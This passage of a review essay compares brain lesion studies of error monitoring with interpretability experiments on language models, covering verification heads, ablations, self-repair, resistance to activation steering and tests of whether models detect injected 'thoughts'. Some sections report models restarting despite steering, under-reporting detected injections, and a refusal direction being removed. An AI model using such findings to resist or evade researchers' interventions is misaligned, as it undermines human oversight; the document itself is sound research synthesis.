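| Neither | 0% | 0% |

The single lesion now lowers the error-detection rate by only four percentage points. A participant who makes 32 errors in 400 trials would miss about one more of them than before. With patient groups as small as those described earlier, even the original 24-point drop could go unnoticed.

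The rise to 80% might also reflect a change in caution rather than better detection. In that case, d′ would stay the same and false alarms would increase, for example from 2% to about 7% of correct responses.

Brains contain pairs of regions that can compensate for each other's loss. *Methods matter* describes two regions that can each trigger eye movements in monkeys, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus. Permanently removing either one causes only a temporary impairment, but removing both causes a lasting one. In *Recovery of Impaired Songs Following Unilateral But Not Bilateral Lesions*, finches with damage to one side of Uva, a region of the thalamus involved in song, largely recovered their songs in less than 15 days, while birds with damage on both sides still sang badly after 35 days. The birds with one-sided damage produced normal syllables but in slightly different sequences,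 a change that a score based only on the sound of each syllable would have missed.

### What null and positive results can mean

If an intervention leaves error monitoring unchanged, the targeted region may have no role in it, or another region may have taken over. The intervention may also have left enough tissue intact for the region to keep working, or its effect may have faded before most of the trials. Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that a negative result can't rule out a causal role for the silenced area.

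Such compensation weakens the case that people don't need the dACC. Modirrousta and Fellows tested their patients at least six months after a stroke, long enough for any of these forms of compensation to develop, and three of the five had damage on only one side. Even if these patients reported errors normally, that would not show that healthy people report errors without using the dACC.

A positive result also has several possible explanations. The region may provide information about errors, or it may only keep another circuit working. The intervention may also have spread to neighbouring tissue or made the task harder. The patients who lost their trial-by-trial adjustment immediately after a cingulotomy had little time to compensate, but connected regions also had little time to recover from the sudden loss. If the same patients still lacked the adjustment weeks later, a temporary disturbance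 would be a less likely explanation.

Some impairments of self-judgement persist after permanent damage. In *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions*, patients with damage to the front of the prefrontal cortex were as accurate as healthy people on a visual task and equally confident on average, but their confidence was a poorer guide to which of their answers were right. Patients with temporal lobe damage did not have this problem, so brain damage in general can't explain it.

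Permanent lesions can also cause connected regions to degenerate, so even this deficit may have an indirect cause. The deficit did not affect all self-judgement, because the same patients' confidence in their memories matched the accuracy of those memories as well as it did in healthy people.

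## Removing and restoring error signals in language models

Monkeys relearned a lost ability over hundreds of trials while part of their cortex was silenced. A language model cannot do this when a researcher switches off part of it, because its weights stay fixed. But other components may carry the same information as the part that was switched off, so a null result is still ambiguous.

Three studies have intervened on the parts of models that seem to check answers. In the first, a model compared its own calculations with a number in the prompt. In the second, models judged worked sums that the researchers wrote, and in the third, models judged their own answers to trivia questions.

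### Finding the parts that accept a solution

Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, used reinforcement learning to train a model with three billion parameters on CountDown, a puzzle in which the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. For example, given 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, one solution is 40 × 14 / 20. The training rewarded the model for right answers and for laying out its reasoning in the required format.

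After training, the model always reasoned in the same way, trying one combination after another and marking each "(not 28)" or "(this works)". The researchers could therefore study the moment just before it wrote "not" or "this".

They looked for the relevant components from both ends of the model. Starting from the output, they trained a linear probe at each layer to tell right attempts from wrong ones. The probes were usually more than 90% accurate after the first few layers. In each layer they then picked the 50 neurons whose output was closest to the probe's "right" direction and the 50 closest to its "wrong" direction. Many of these neurons made words with a matching meaning more likely, such as "exactly" for "right" neurons and the Chinese for "failed" for "wrong" ones. Switching off the "right" neurons made the model less certain about a correct solution, but "this" remained its most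 likely next word.

Starting from the input, Lee and colleagues reasoned that the model must compare each result with the target number, so they searched for attention heads that put at least 10% of their attention on the target when the model reached a correct solution. They found 33 among the model's 576 heads and call them previous-token heads, because they attend to an earlier occurrence of the current token. Nearly all of them are in the first 22 of the model's 36 layers, while most of the interpretable neurons are in the second half, so the heads could activate the neurons.

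To narrow down the 33 heads, the researchers calculated from the model's weights how strongly each one would drive the "right" neurons. They then switched off heads in order of this score until the model no longer accepted any correct solution. Switching off three heads, all in layer 17, was enough. The researchers call these three "verification heads".

### Switching off 33 heads, or only three

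The main test used 300 puzzles that the model had originally solved and marked as solved. The researchers set the chosen heads to zero whenever the model was about to mark an attempt. They then counted how often it reached a correct solution but failed to accept it.

With all 33 heads off, the model almost always marked correct solutions as wrong and went on trying other combinations. Switching off only the three verification heads worked nearly as well. Random sets of 33 or three heads, drawn five times each, did not have this effect. Switching off the three verification heads also cut the activity of most of the "right" neurons to around zero or below, as expected if the heads drive them.

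Switching off both the "right" and "wrong" neurons disrupted verification more than switching off the "right" neurons alone, even though the "wrong" neurons should be inactive after a correct solution. In this kind of network, an inactive neuron has a slightly negative output. An inactive "wrong" neuron therefore pushes the model slightly towards "right", and setting its output to zero removes that push.

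The three heads are necessary as a group in this model, but switching off other groups also stops verification. Three other ways of ranking the heads produced sets of eight, 17 and 17 heads that each had this effect. One of the three verification heads is in all of these sets. Each of the other two is missing from one set, and verification still stopped with that head left on. Lee and colleagues did not report the effect of switching off the shared head alone, and they describe the verification heads as a critical part of a larger circuit that they have not fully traced.

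The design protects task performance fairly well. The heads worked normally while the model was calculating, and the score counted only cases where it had reached a solution, so poor arithmetic can't explain the failures. But the heads may only fetch the target number, without which the model can't check anything. The experiment does not show whether they also compare the solution with the target.

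The researchers also tested only correct solutions, so they could not calculate d′ or rule out that the model had just become much more likely to write "not". The intervention made the model fail to recognize its correct solutions, whereas lesion studies of error monitoring usually test whether people miss their mistakes.

### A larger model rejects a solution and then accepts it

Lee and colleagues repeated the test on the model from before the CountDown training, after giving it five worked examples. As before, switching off the previous-token heads made the model reject nearly all correct solutions, at least at first, but switching off only the three verification heads had a weaker effect. Lee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads.

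They then tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model. They lowered the attention threshold to 5%, which selected 552 of 1,920 heads, and their scoring method reduced these to 351. With either set of heads turned off, the model usually marked a correct solution as wrong, wrote "Wait", redid the sum and accepted it. Turning off the smaller set was more effective, so some of the extra heads may not help with verification.

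The effect depended heavily on the number of heads switched off. With a threshold of 10%, switching off the selected heads stopped the model from accepting a solution in only 0.4% of cases and delayed acceptance in another 25%. With a threshold of 2.5%, the model often stopped following the format of the task. Researchers who inject muscimol face the same choice between silencing too little and too much. A set of 351 heads is also 18% of the model's heads, too large a share to give a precise location.

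The delayed acceptance may have a simpler explanation than the bigger verification circuit that Lee and colleagues suggest for the larger model. If they switched the heads off only when the model was about to mark an attempt, as in the first experiment, the heads were working again by the time it wrote "Wait". The model could then reread its sum and detect that it matched the target. The small model could have done the same, but its training may have left it with a fixed routine of moving on to the next combination. Keeping the heads off for the rest of the text would show whether the larger model has another way to check.

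### Small models that compare digits

Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, found a more superficial kind of checking in four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. The models read a short problem, such as how many apples Jane has if she starts with 5 and gets 8 more, followed by a solution: "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." In half of the prompts, the researchers planted a wrong number in either the equation or the final sentence. The models then had to say whether the reasoning was valid.

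To trace the circuit, they needed to know how much each connection between components contributes to the verdict. Activation patching would answer this, but it requires a separate run for every connection. They instead used an approximation called edge attribution patching, which needs only a few runs in total:

estimated effect = (activity in the flawed prompt − activity in the correct prompt) × slope

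The slope is the change in the model's preference for "invalid" over "valid" per unit of extra activity. If a connection's activity is 2 units higher in the flawed prompt and the slope is 0.3, its estimated effect is 0.6. The method treats the slope as constant, so its estimates can be wrong for large changes.

The researchers ranked the connections by the size of this effect and added them, strongest first, until the selected connections alone reproduced 99–101% of the full model's preference. This took roughly 100 to 900 connections for each of eight wordings of the problem, less than 0.1% of the total. Most of them were in the middle layers, at the position of the final answer.

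Several attention heads in these circuits, which Bertolazzi and colleagues call consistency heads, compare digits. At each digit of the final answer, such a head attends strongly to the digit in the same position in the equation's result if the two are the same. If the equation gives 16 and the final sentence 13, the head attends to the first digit, which is 1 in both numbers, but not to the second.

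A model that relies on them should miss an error that appears in both the equation and the final answer, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." The table shows how often each model both rejected the flawed solution and accepted the correct one, so a model that called everything valid would score zero.

| Model | Error in the equation only | Same error in both places |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 61% | 12% |
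| Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | 99% | 3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88% | 12% |
| Phi-3 Mini 3.8B | 90% | 41% |

The researchers then recorded the attention patterns of two to six consistency heads in each model on a prompt with an error only in the equation. They copied these patterns into a run where the same error appeared twice. This made the models detect many more of these repeated errors, and copying the patterns of randomly chosen heads did not have a comparable effect.

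This shows that the heads' activity can be sufficient to change the verdict. However, the researchers multiplied the copied patterns by 3.1 to 3.4, so the heads may not have this effect in a normal run. The study reports no experiment with the heads turned off, so it does not establish that they are necessary.

It is also unclear whether the patching improved error detection. A head that only compares digits cannot distinguish a repeated error from a correct solution. The copied pattern in effect signaled a mismatch to later layers although the numbers matched, and the solution happened to be wrong for another reason. If the same pattern also made the models reject correct solutions, the patching would only have made them more likely to answer "invalid". Bertolazzi and colleagues patched only the flawed prompts. Patching the correct ones would be the network version of making a correct response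 seem wrong, an experiment that has not yet been done for the frontal cortex.

### Why the right sum arrives too late

The models missed these errors even though they could add. When the prompt stopped at the equals sign, all four gave the right sum every time. Bertolazzi and colleagues also traced the circuits that compute the sum and found them mainly in the upper layers, above the heads that do the checking.

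Layer order matters because a head in layer 12 can read what the first 11 layers have written but not what layer 20 will write. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a linear probe could read the correct sum only in the higher layers, so the lower-layer consistency heads had no correct sum to compare with the written one. Pre-SMA neurons in monkeys can also signal too late, since on failed switch trials they fire only after the eyes have moved.

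The other models fit this explanation less well. The probe had some success reading the correct sum in the middle layers of both Phi-3 Mini, which was the best at detecting repeated errors, and Qwen 2.5 Math, which was the worst. Having the correct sum early enough may help a model detect these errors, but the model also has to use it.

To test the explanation, the researchers copied information from an upper layer to a lower one. At the first digit of the written result, a model is already predicting the second, so its upper layers there should represent the correct second digit. The researchers took the layer 22 activity at the first digit in Qwen 2.5 1.5B and added it to layer 1 at the second digit. The model's accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points, and its accuracy on errors in the equation alone did not fall much. The gains were also large in Qwen 2.5 Math and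 Phi-3 Mini but modest in Llama.

Supplying the right sum to the lower layers gives better evidence than patching the attention heads, because it gives the model information it lacked rather than a ready-made signal of disagreement. At least three of the models could evidently use the right sum if it reached those layers. The study did not test whether the added activity changed the models' own calculations. It also covered only sums of two single-digit numbers, with errors that the models had not made themselves.

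### Asking a model to verify its own answer

Planted errors may be easier to catch than a model's own, because a model tends to make mistakes where its knowledge is poor. Kumaran and colleagues tested this with Gemma 3 27B. On the same questions, its d′ was 1.78 for its own answers, 2.57 for plausible wrong answers from another model, and 5.08 for wrong answers from an unrelated topic.

In the main experiment, the model first answered a trivia question and stated its confidence. It then saw the question and its own answer again and had to reply "Y" or "N" to whether the answer was correct. Finally, it answered the question again. The model always chose its most probable next token, so a better second answer couldn't come from random sampling.

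Gemma's accuracy rose from 75.5% on its first answers to 79.2% on its second. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected, compared with 27% of those it had accepted. About a third of the changed answers were right in both groups, so detecting an error made Gemma more likely to change its answer but did not make the new answer more likely to be right.

The aim was to test whether the verdict depends on a signal separate from the one that produced the answer. Among wrong answers, token probabilities hardly predicted which ones Gemma would reject (AUROC 0.53). Its stated confidence did better (0.70), and a linear probe at the line break right after the answer reached 0.96. That line break comes before the instruction to verify, so the model had largely formed its verdict before receiving the instruction.

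### Restoring one token after the answer

To test whether the model uses this signal, the researchers took 1,000 questions and replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, which left the model with no particular answer to judge. Then they restored the normal activity at a single position and layer. The table shows d′ at the layer where restoring each position helped most.

| Condition | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
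|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 1.17 | 1.44 |
| Answer replaced by averages | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| Last answer token restored | 1.23 (layer 15) | 1.19 (layer 10) |
| Line break restored | 0.89 (layer 30) | 1.25 (layer 15) |
| Last token of the prompt restored | 1.25 (layer 35) | 1.45 (layer 19) |
| Token after the line break restored | No recovery | No recovery |

In Gemma, restoring activity at the line break recovered 0.80 of the 1.08 points of d′ lost, or 74%. Activity at this one position is therefore sufficient for most of the model's error detection when the rest of the model is in place.

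Qwen kept a d′ of 0.83 even without a readable answer, probably because the question alone indicates how hard it is. A model that outputs "N" more often for hard questions will flag some errors without checking its answers. Researchers who measure error detection in people face the same problem if some trials are much harder than others.

### Removing one token, or two

In a second experiment, Kumaran and colleagues left the answer intact and replaced the activity at one or two positions with an average. The table gives d′ at the layers where replacing both had the clearest effect.

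| Position removed | Gemma 3 27B, layer 27 | Qwen 2.5 7B, layer 15 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | 1.44 |
| Line break | Changed by 0.06 | Changed by 0.14 at most |
| Last answer token | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Both | 0.31 | 0.45 |

Removing the line break alone had almost no effect at this layer or any other. But in Gemma, removing it together with the last answer token lowered d′ by 0.89, twice the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. The line break is therefore not necessary by itself, and the two positions are partly redundant at these layers.

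These differences are probably not noise. At the main experiment's hit and false-alarm rates, a d′ based on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 0.13. The gap between 0.82 and 0.31 is much larger than that, and it appears in both models. A change of 0.06, though, would be hard to distinguish from no change.

Removing the last answer token at layer 22 abolished Gemma's error detection (d′ of −0.21), but removing it at layer 30 did no harm. This would make sense if the line break copied information from the answer between those layers. Around layer 27, both positions would then hold a version of the same information, so losing either one would matter less. The redundancy does not mean that Gemma has two independent ways of detecting errors, which could catch different mistakes.

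The intervention couldn't affect task performance, because the model had already written its answer. Few brain studies can guarantee this. But the last answer token also carries part of the answer, so removing it may have hidden what the model was supposed to judge, as Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge. They also didn't test whether the same interventions would impair other yes-or-no judgements, such as whether the answer is the name of a person, so the loss might not be specific to error detection.

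### Activity that predicts the verdict without affecting it

Linear probes could also predict Gemma's verdict from the token right after the line break and from later tokens in the instruction. Restoring the token one place or nine places after the line break recovered none of the lost error detection, and removing either changed d′ by less than 0.03.

The failed restoration is the more informative result. Removing one of several copies might have no effect even if the model normally uses all of them, but restoring a position that later layers use should help at least a little when the other copies are missing. These tests covered one position at a time, so a group of positions might still contribute together.

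### Does the line break hold a verdict or a copy of the answer?

Restoring the line break might have helped because it contains a summary of the answer, which later layers evaluate. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility for confidence ratings in an earlier study, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* They showed Gemma 3 27B its own answers and asked it to choose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

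Researchers took the activity at the line break from a question where Gemma was unsure and inserted it into a run where Gemma was confident. Gemma's stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. The reverse swap raised it. Swaps between two questions with similar confidence caused much less change, so the effect did not come simply from inserting activity from another answer. The activity at the line break evidently carries information about confidence that is not tied to a particular answer. Nobody has reported the same swap for the "Y" or "N" verdict in the verification study, where it would be just as useful.

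The confidence study also blocked attention between certain positions to trace how information about the answer reaches the rating. Blocking attention from the line break to the answer changed about 20% of the ratings, with the largest effect at layers 22 to 28. Blocking attention from the last token of the prompt to the line break changed about 21%, mostly at layers 30 to 36. Blocking attention from the last token directly to the question or answer changed only about 10%, no more than in a control condition. The model therefore seems to evaluate the answer at the line break and retrieve the result later, when it produces a rating.

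This route was visible only with a very short instruction. With the full instruction of more than a hundred tokens, blocking the link between the line break and the last token had no effect, presumably because the information could travel through the tokens in between. Removing the line break alone also did not disrupt the ratings of Magistral Small, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its reasoning text carried the same information in many places. In Gemma, removing the line break partly disrupted the confidence ratings but left the yes-or-no verdicts intact. A ten-level scale may register changes too small to turn a "Y" into an "N".

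### A signal of commitment as well as correctness

Kumaran and colleagues conclude from the verification study that the line break encodes both whether an answer is likely to be wrong and whether the model could fix it. The evidence that it encodes whether the model could fix an answer is weaker. Among 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, the probe predicted which new answers would be right with an AUROC of only 0.61, although confidence and the other outward signals did no better than chance. The result was stronger when the wrong answers came from another model (0.81 to 0.86). It also held in a second task, where Gemma judged whether one sentence follows from another (0.86). All of the evidence about correction comes from probes, because the researchers intervened only on the verdict about trivia answers.

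Even the first part needs qualifying. In the verification study, the probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of Gemma's verdict but at only 0.46 with whether the answer was correct. Kumaran (2026) examined this difference directly in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. Models answered questions, stated their confidence, and later chose whether to show the answer to a user or reply "I don't know", much as a rat in the odour task could wait for its water or give up.

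In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the line break predicted this later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, but whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. The two probes relied on almost unrelated directions in the model's activity. A probe at the end of the question, before Gemma had answered, predicted the choice much less well (0.68), so most of the signal arose during or after the answer. Kumaran interprets this signal as readiness to stand by an answer. In eight models, stated confidence also predicted the later choice better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16.

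A model's readiness to stand by an answer is somewhat related to whether the answer is correct. All eight models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, and restoring the line break in Gemma 3 raised d′, which a greater willingness to say "N" regardless of correctness would not do. But the signal predicts what the model will do much better than it predicts whether the model is right. Kumaran also led both of the earlier studies, so the agreement among the three is not independent confirmation.

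## Disturbing a language model and watching what it repairs or notices

Researchers can also disturb a language model while it runs and record how it responds. Later components may offset the disturbance so that the output hardly changes, an effect called self-repair. The model may also correct its text or report that something was changed. Each response can occur without the others, so evidence of one is not evidence of the rest.

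*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) measured several responses at once. Whenever a model wrote "the", the software replaced it with an odd word such as "canoe", and the model continued from there. Asked for the capital of Australia, Gemma 4 31B wrote "Canoeberra" and then "Wait, I mean Canberra". It corrected the answer without reporting that anyone had changed its text. The table gives the range across 19 models, each with about 10,000 trials.

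| Response | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Incoherent, or fixated on the odd word | 62–97% |
| Still gave the correct answer | 12–48% |
| Remarked that a word was out of place | 1–46% |
| Stated that a word had been substituted | 0–1.3% |

When models commented on a substitution, they usually attributed it to a typo, a joke of their own or a mistake by the user. One reply was counted as recognising a substitution although it only called "hammock" a typo for "Sunday", so even the lowest figures for recognition may be too high.

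In all 19 models, the tokens after a swap were less predictable than those in a normal answer. Cetoli interprets this as the models internally registering the change. But an odd word makes any text harder to continue, whoever wrote it, so the result doesn't show that the models detected an error of their own.

### How later layers offset a removed component

Suppose a model is choosing between a right word and a wrong one, and each component adds to or subtracts from the right word's lead. Head A adds 4 points. A later component subtracts half of whatever head A adds.

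| Contribution to the right word's lead | Normal run | Head A removed |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | +4 | 0 |
| Later component | −2 | 0 |
| Everything else | +1 | +1 |
| Total | +3 | +1 |

Removing head A lowers the score by 2 points instead of 4, apparently because the later component offsets half of the loss. That component applies the same rule in both runs, so it doesn't need to detect that head A is missing or that the answer has become less certain.

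If head A favoured the wrong word, removing it would improve the answer, and by the same rule the later component would cancel half of the improvement. Self-repair can therefore preserve an error as easily as a correct answer.

Some offsetting comes from an even simpler mechanism, the rescaling of the residual stream to a standard size before each layer uses it. If removing a component makes the stream smaller, the rescaling gives everything that remains more weight.

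Between 2022 and 2024, researchers first described language models compensating for missing components. In GPT-2 small, they found backup attention heads that contribute more when the main heads for a task are missing. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed whole attention layers and found that another layer often compensated, even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off components during training and might have taught the network to keep backups. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads in Pythia-1B over a million tokens of text. The model partly compensated for the removal of many heads in the later layers, but a small loss remained.

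### Counterweights and dormant backups

An ordinary ablation compares only two states, so it can't distinguish a component that switches on after damage from one that was pushing the other way all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, therefore changed a signal by degrees. They used four models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53–57% of the verdict's strength. The researchers varied these neurons' signal and measured how much other components contributed to the verdict:

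contribution = baseline + γ × λ

λ is 1 in the normal run, 0 when the signal is removed and −1 when it is reversed. A component with a negative γ opposes the signal, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. The later component in the example above has a baseline of 0 and a γ of −2.

Most components' contributions changed in a nearly straight line with signal strength, whereas a backup that waited for a failure would stay flat until the signal became weak and then rise. Of 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at two others fairly well (R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model). The researchers selected components linked to words about truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for the rest of the network.

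Other components do seem to lie dormant. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Removing the three main heads changed the correct name's lead, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing them together with eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

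Gong and colleagues then tested whether they could find the backups without knowing in advance which heads they were. They measured the effect of removing each head twice, once with the main heads present and once without them. The increase in effect identified the backups with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that examined only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage did not reveal the backups, so the backups respond to the loss of particular heads and not to damage in general. The method resembles the second disturbance that brain researchers use to show that another region has taken over.

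Counterweights and backups can operate together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that as ten heads were removed from Pythia-410M one after another, the backup response grew, while a standing suppression of the same signal faded almost to zero.

A dormant backup doesn't need to detect an error either. It could follow a fixed rule such as "add 3 points unless head A has already written the answer". Ahmad and colleagues also tested only statements that the models had judged correctly, so the models' components were making up for the loss of a correct signal, not correcting a mistake.

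Models can also recover silently from damaged input. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small networks on undamaged number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. The networks could often still predict the next number after the researchers corrupted part of a sequence, although their training never rewarded them for spotting corruption. The remaining numbers may have been enough to reveal the pattern. In larger pretrained models, a linear probe on the first layer's activity predicted which damaged prompts would lead to a wrong answer (AUROC 0.78), but this doesn't show that the models used that information.

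### Restarting an answer during steering

Visible corrections are better candidates for error monitoring. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models 38 practical questions, such as how to calculate a probability. While a model answered, they steered it towards an unrelated topic by boosting one sparse-autoencoder latent at every token, adjusting the strength so that first attempts averaged about 30 out of 100. Another language model scored the attempts and counted a new attempt only when the answer contained an explicit phrase such as "wait, that's not right".

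In one example, Llama-3.3-70B started to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better explanation, even though the steering was still on.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its answers, and in 3.8% of all its answers it restarted and improved. The other four models restarted and improved in less than 1% of their answers. They were all smaller, but three of them belonged to a different family, Gemma 2, so differences in design or training could also explain the gap. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 trials.

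McKenzie and colleagues looked for the mechanism by pairing questions with their own answers and with answers to other questions. They found 26 latents that responded differently to the two kinds of pair, and set them to zero during steering.

| Llama-3.3-70B under steering | Restarted | Restarted and improved |
|---|---|---|
| No latents removed | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| The 26 latents removed | 5.5% | 2.8% |
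| 26 random latents removed | 7.9% | 4.2% |

The random latents were active about as often and as strongly as the chosen ones, so the drop was not a general effect of removing active latents. The first attempts were also about equally good in all three conditions. But three-quarters of the restarts still occurred, so much of the mechanism must lie elsewhere or have a substitute, as with the verification heads in larger models.

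In a further test on 20 new questions, the share of answers that restarted and improved fell from 5.0% to 3.8%, but this is a difference of about three answers because each condition had fewer than 240.

The latents were originally called "off-topic detectors", but the name was dropped after comments from reviewers. Only about half of them were more active during off-topic text, while most of the others showed the opposite pattern or little difference. Removing either group reduced restarts by a similar amount. If the latents were detectors, removing the ones that respond to off-topic text should have had the larger effect. The automatic labels for such latents are unreliable, and several described things like document formatting.

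### Reading the text or monitoring the activity

A steered model might detect its error from the unusual activity inside it or from the off-topic text it has already written. McKenzie and colleagues separated these possibilities by giving an unsteered copy of the model the beginning of the same off-topic answer, presented as its own writing, and letting it continue. This copy could detect the error only from the text.

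| Condition | Restarted | Restarts that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, after 500 off-topic characters | 7.0% | About 95% |
| Unsteered, after 1,100 characters | 13.5% | About 95% |
| Unsteered, after 1,500 characters | 11.3% | About 95% |
| Unsteered, after 2,000 characters | 11.9% | About 95% |
| Steered throughout, same questions | 2–3% | About 50% |

The unsteered model restarted more often, so reading off-topic text is enough to cause a restart. The steered model may have had fewer reasons to restart, since steering doesn't push every answer off topic. That affects the comparison of rates but not the conclusion that off-topic text is enough. The control also can't rule out that internal signals contribute when steering is on.

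A model that restarts after reading its own text is still monitoring its errors, because nobody tells it that it is wrong. This is closer to proofreading a sentence than to the signal that cuts a wrong key press short, and it gives no reason to look for a circuit that detects steering.

The improvement after the restart is harder to explain, because the steering continues and should pull the model off topic again. Recent on-topic text might be enough to keep it on topic. To test this, the researchers took 447 episodes in which the model had restarted and improved, and compared the text after the restart with two other steered continuations. One started from nothing, and the other followed an on-topic passage from an unsteered run, matched in length to the text after the restart. Relevance scores were 8.7 with no preceding text, 30.4 after the matched passage and 54.5 for the model's own text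 after a restart.

On-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the wording of a correction may be especially effective at keeping the model on topic, or that self-correction activates other mechanisms. The model might also use the steering as a clue to what it should avoid.

Selection may also explain some of the difference. All 447 restarts had led to a better answer, whereas the other continuations did not have to succeed to be included. Generating new continuations from the moment of each restart, and keeping the failures, would give a fairer comparison.

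A model can also be made to restart more often without correcting itself better. An instruction to stop and get back on track after going off topic raised Llama-3.3-70B's restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed at about half. Training Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction also made it restart more often without raising the success rate. The extra restarts may reflect a greater readiness to write "wait", much as a person can become readier to press an error key. Giving the same instruction to an unsteered model and counting needless restarts would help test this.

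### Asking a model whether a thought was injected

To rule out that a model noticed a disturbance by reading its own output, its report has to come before the disturbance affects the text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) used this approach with several of Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey told a model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activity and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials, he added a direction for a concept such as "dust" to the model's activity. He computed this direction by recording the model's activity when it was asked about that word and subtracting its average activity for other words.

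A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. A trial failed if the model first denied an injection, wrote "amphitheaters", and only then remarked that this was odd, because it could have noticed the oddity by reading its own output.

Claude Opus 4.1, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The injections also didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no", so a general tendency to agree does not explain the result.

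Random directions had to be much stronger than meaningful ones to have any effect, and even then Claude reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials. This suggests that meaningful directions are easier to detect. However, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that two directions of equal size can disrupt a network to very different degrees, so a random one may go unreported because it disrupts the network less.

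### Detecting an injection without identifying it

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models. At the best layers, Qwen3-235B reported 54% of injections and Llama 3.1 405B reported 32%, but neither named the injected concept correctly more than 14% of the time. Qwen gave no false alarms in 30 trials and Llama gave none in 50, but with so few trials the true rates could be as high as about 10% and 6%.

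The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. "Apple" made up 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common one. The models seemed to detect that something was unusual without identifying what it was.

Injections also led Qwen to agree with false statements. At one of the most effective settings, in 29% of trials it said it felt as if it had hands, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were lower than its rate of reporting an injection, so there is still some evidence of detection. But at many other layers, Qwen was just as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Measuring false alarms only in undisturbed runs is therefore not enough to establish detection, because the disturbance itself can change how readily a model says "yes".

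In smaller models, a general shift towards answering "yes" may account for all reports of injections. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested 40 combinations of layer and strength in Llama-3.1-8B and found that this shift fully explained the model's reports. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) avoids the problem by replacing yes and no with a choice between "none" and ten positions.

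### A default answer of "No"

Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced the reports in Gemma 3 27B and found a group of latents, which they call gates, that make the model answer "No". The gates are most active when nothing is injected. Many latents in earlier layers respond to injections, each to a different range of directions, and suppress the gates.

When the researchers reset the gates to their values from an undisturbed run, reports of injections fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They also copied the gates' activity from injected runs into undisturbed ones, and Gemma then reported an injection in up to 25% of trials, although there was none. This intervention produced false reports about the model's own state. Stimulating the pre-SMA might have a similar effect if it could make a correct response seem wrong, but Gemma's false reports were about injections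 rather than answers.

Before Gemma was trained as an assistant, it reported an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, false alarms disappeared only after training on pairs of better and worse responses. This training seems to make "No" the default answer, which unusual activity can override.

Models may detect more injections than they report. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into an earlier part of a conversation. Qwen-32B normally denied the injection, but its middle layers contained signs of detection that weakened in the last layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the share of injections the model reported rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

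Higher report rates don't always mean better detection. Macar and colleagues removed a direction that leads Gemma to refuse requests, and the share of weak injections it reported rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Afterwards, its d′, a measure of how well it distinguishes injections from their absence, was about 1.8. We can't calculate d′ for the original model because it had no false alarms, but if its true false-alarm rate were 0.1%, d′ would be about 1.9. The change may therefore have made Gemma more likely to say "yes" without making it better at detecting injections.

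A second intervention is harder to explain this way. The researchers trained a single direction and added it to Gemma's activity throughout each run, which raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points with no false alarms.

### An unusual state or a change from outside

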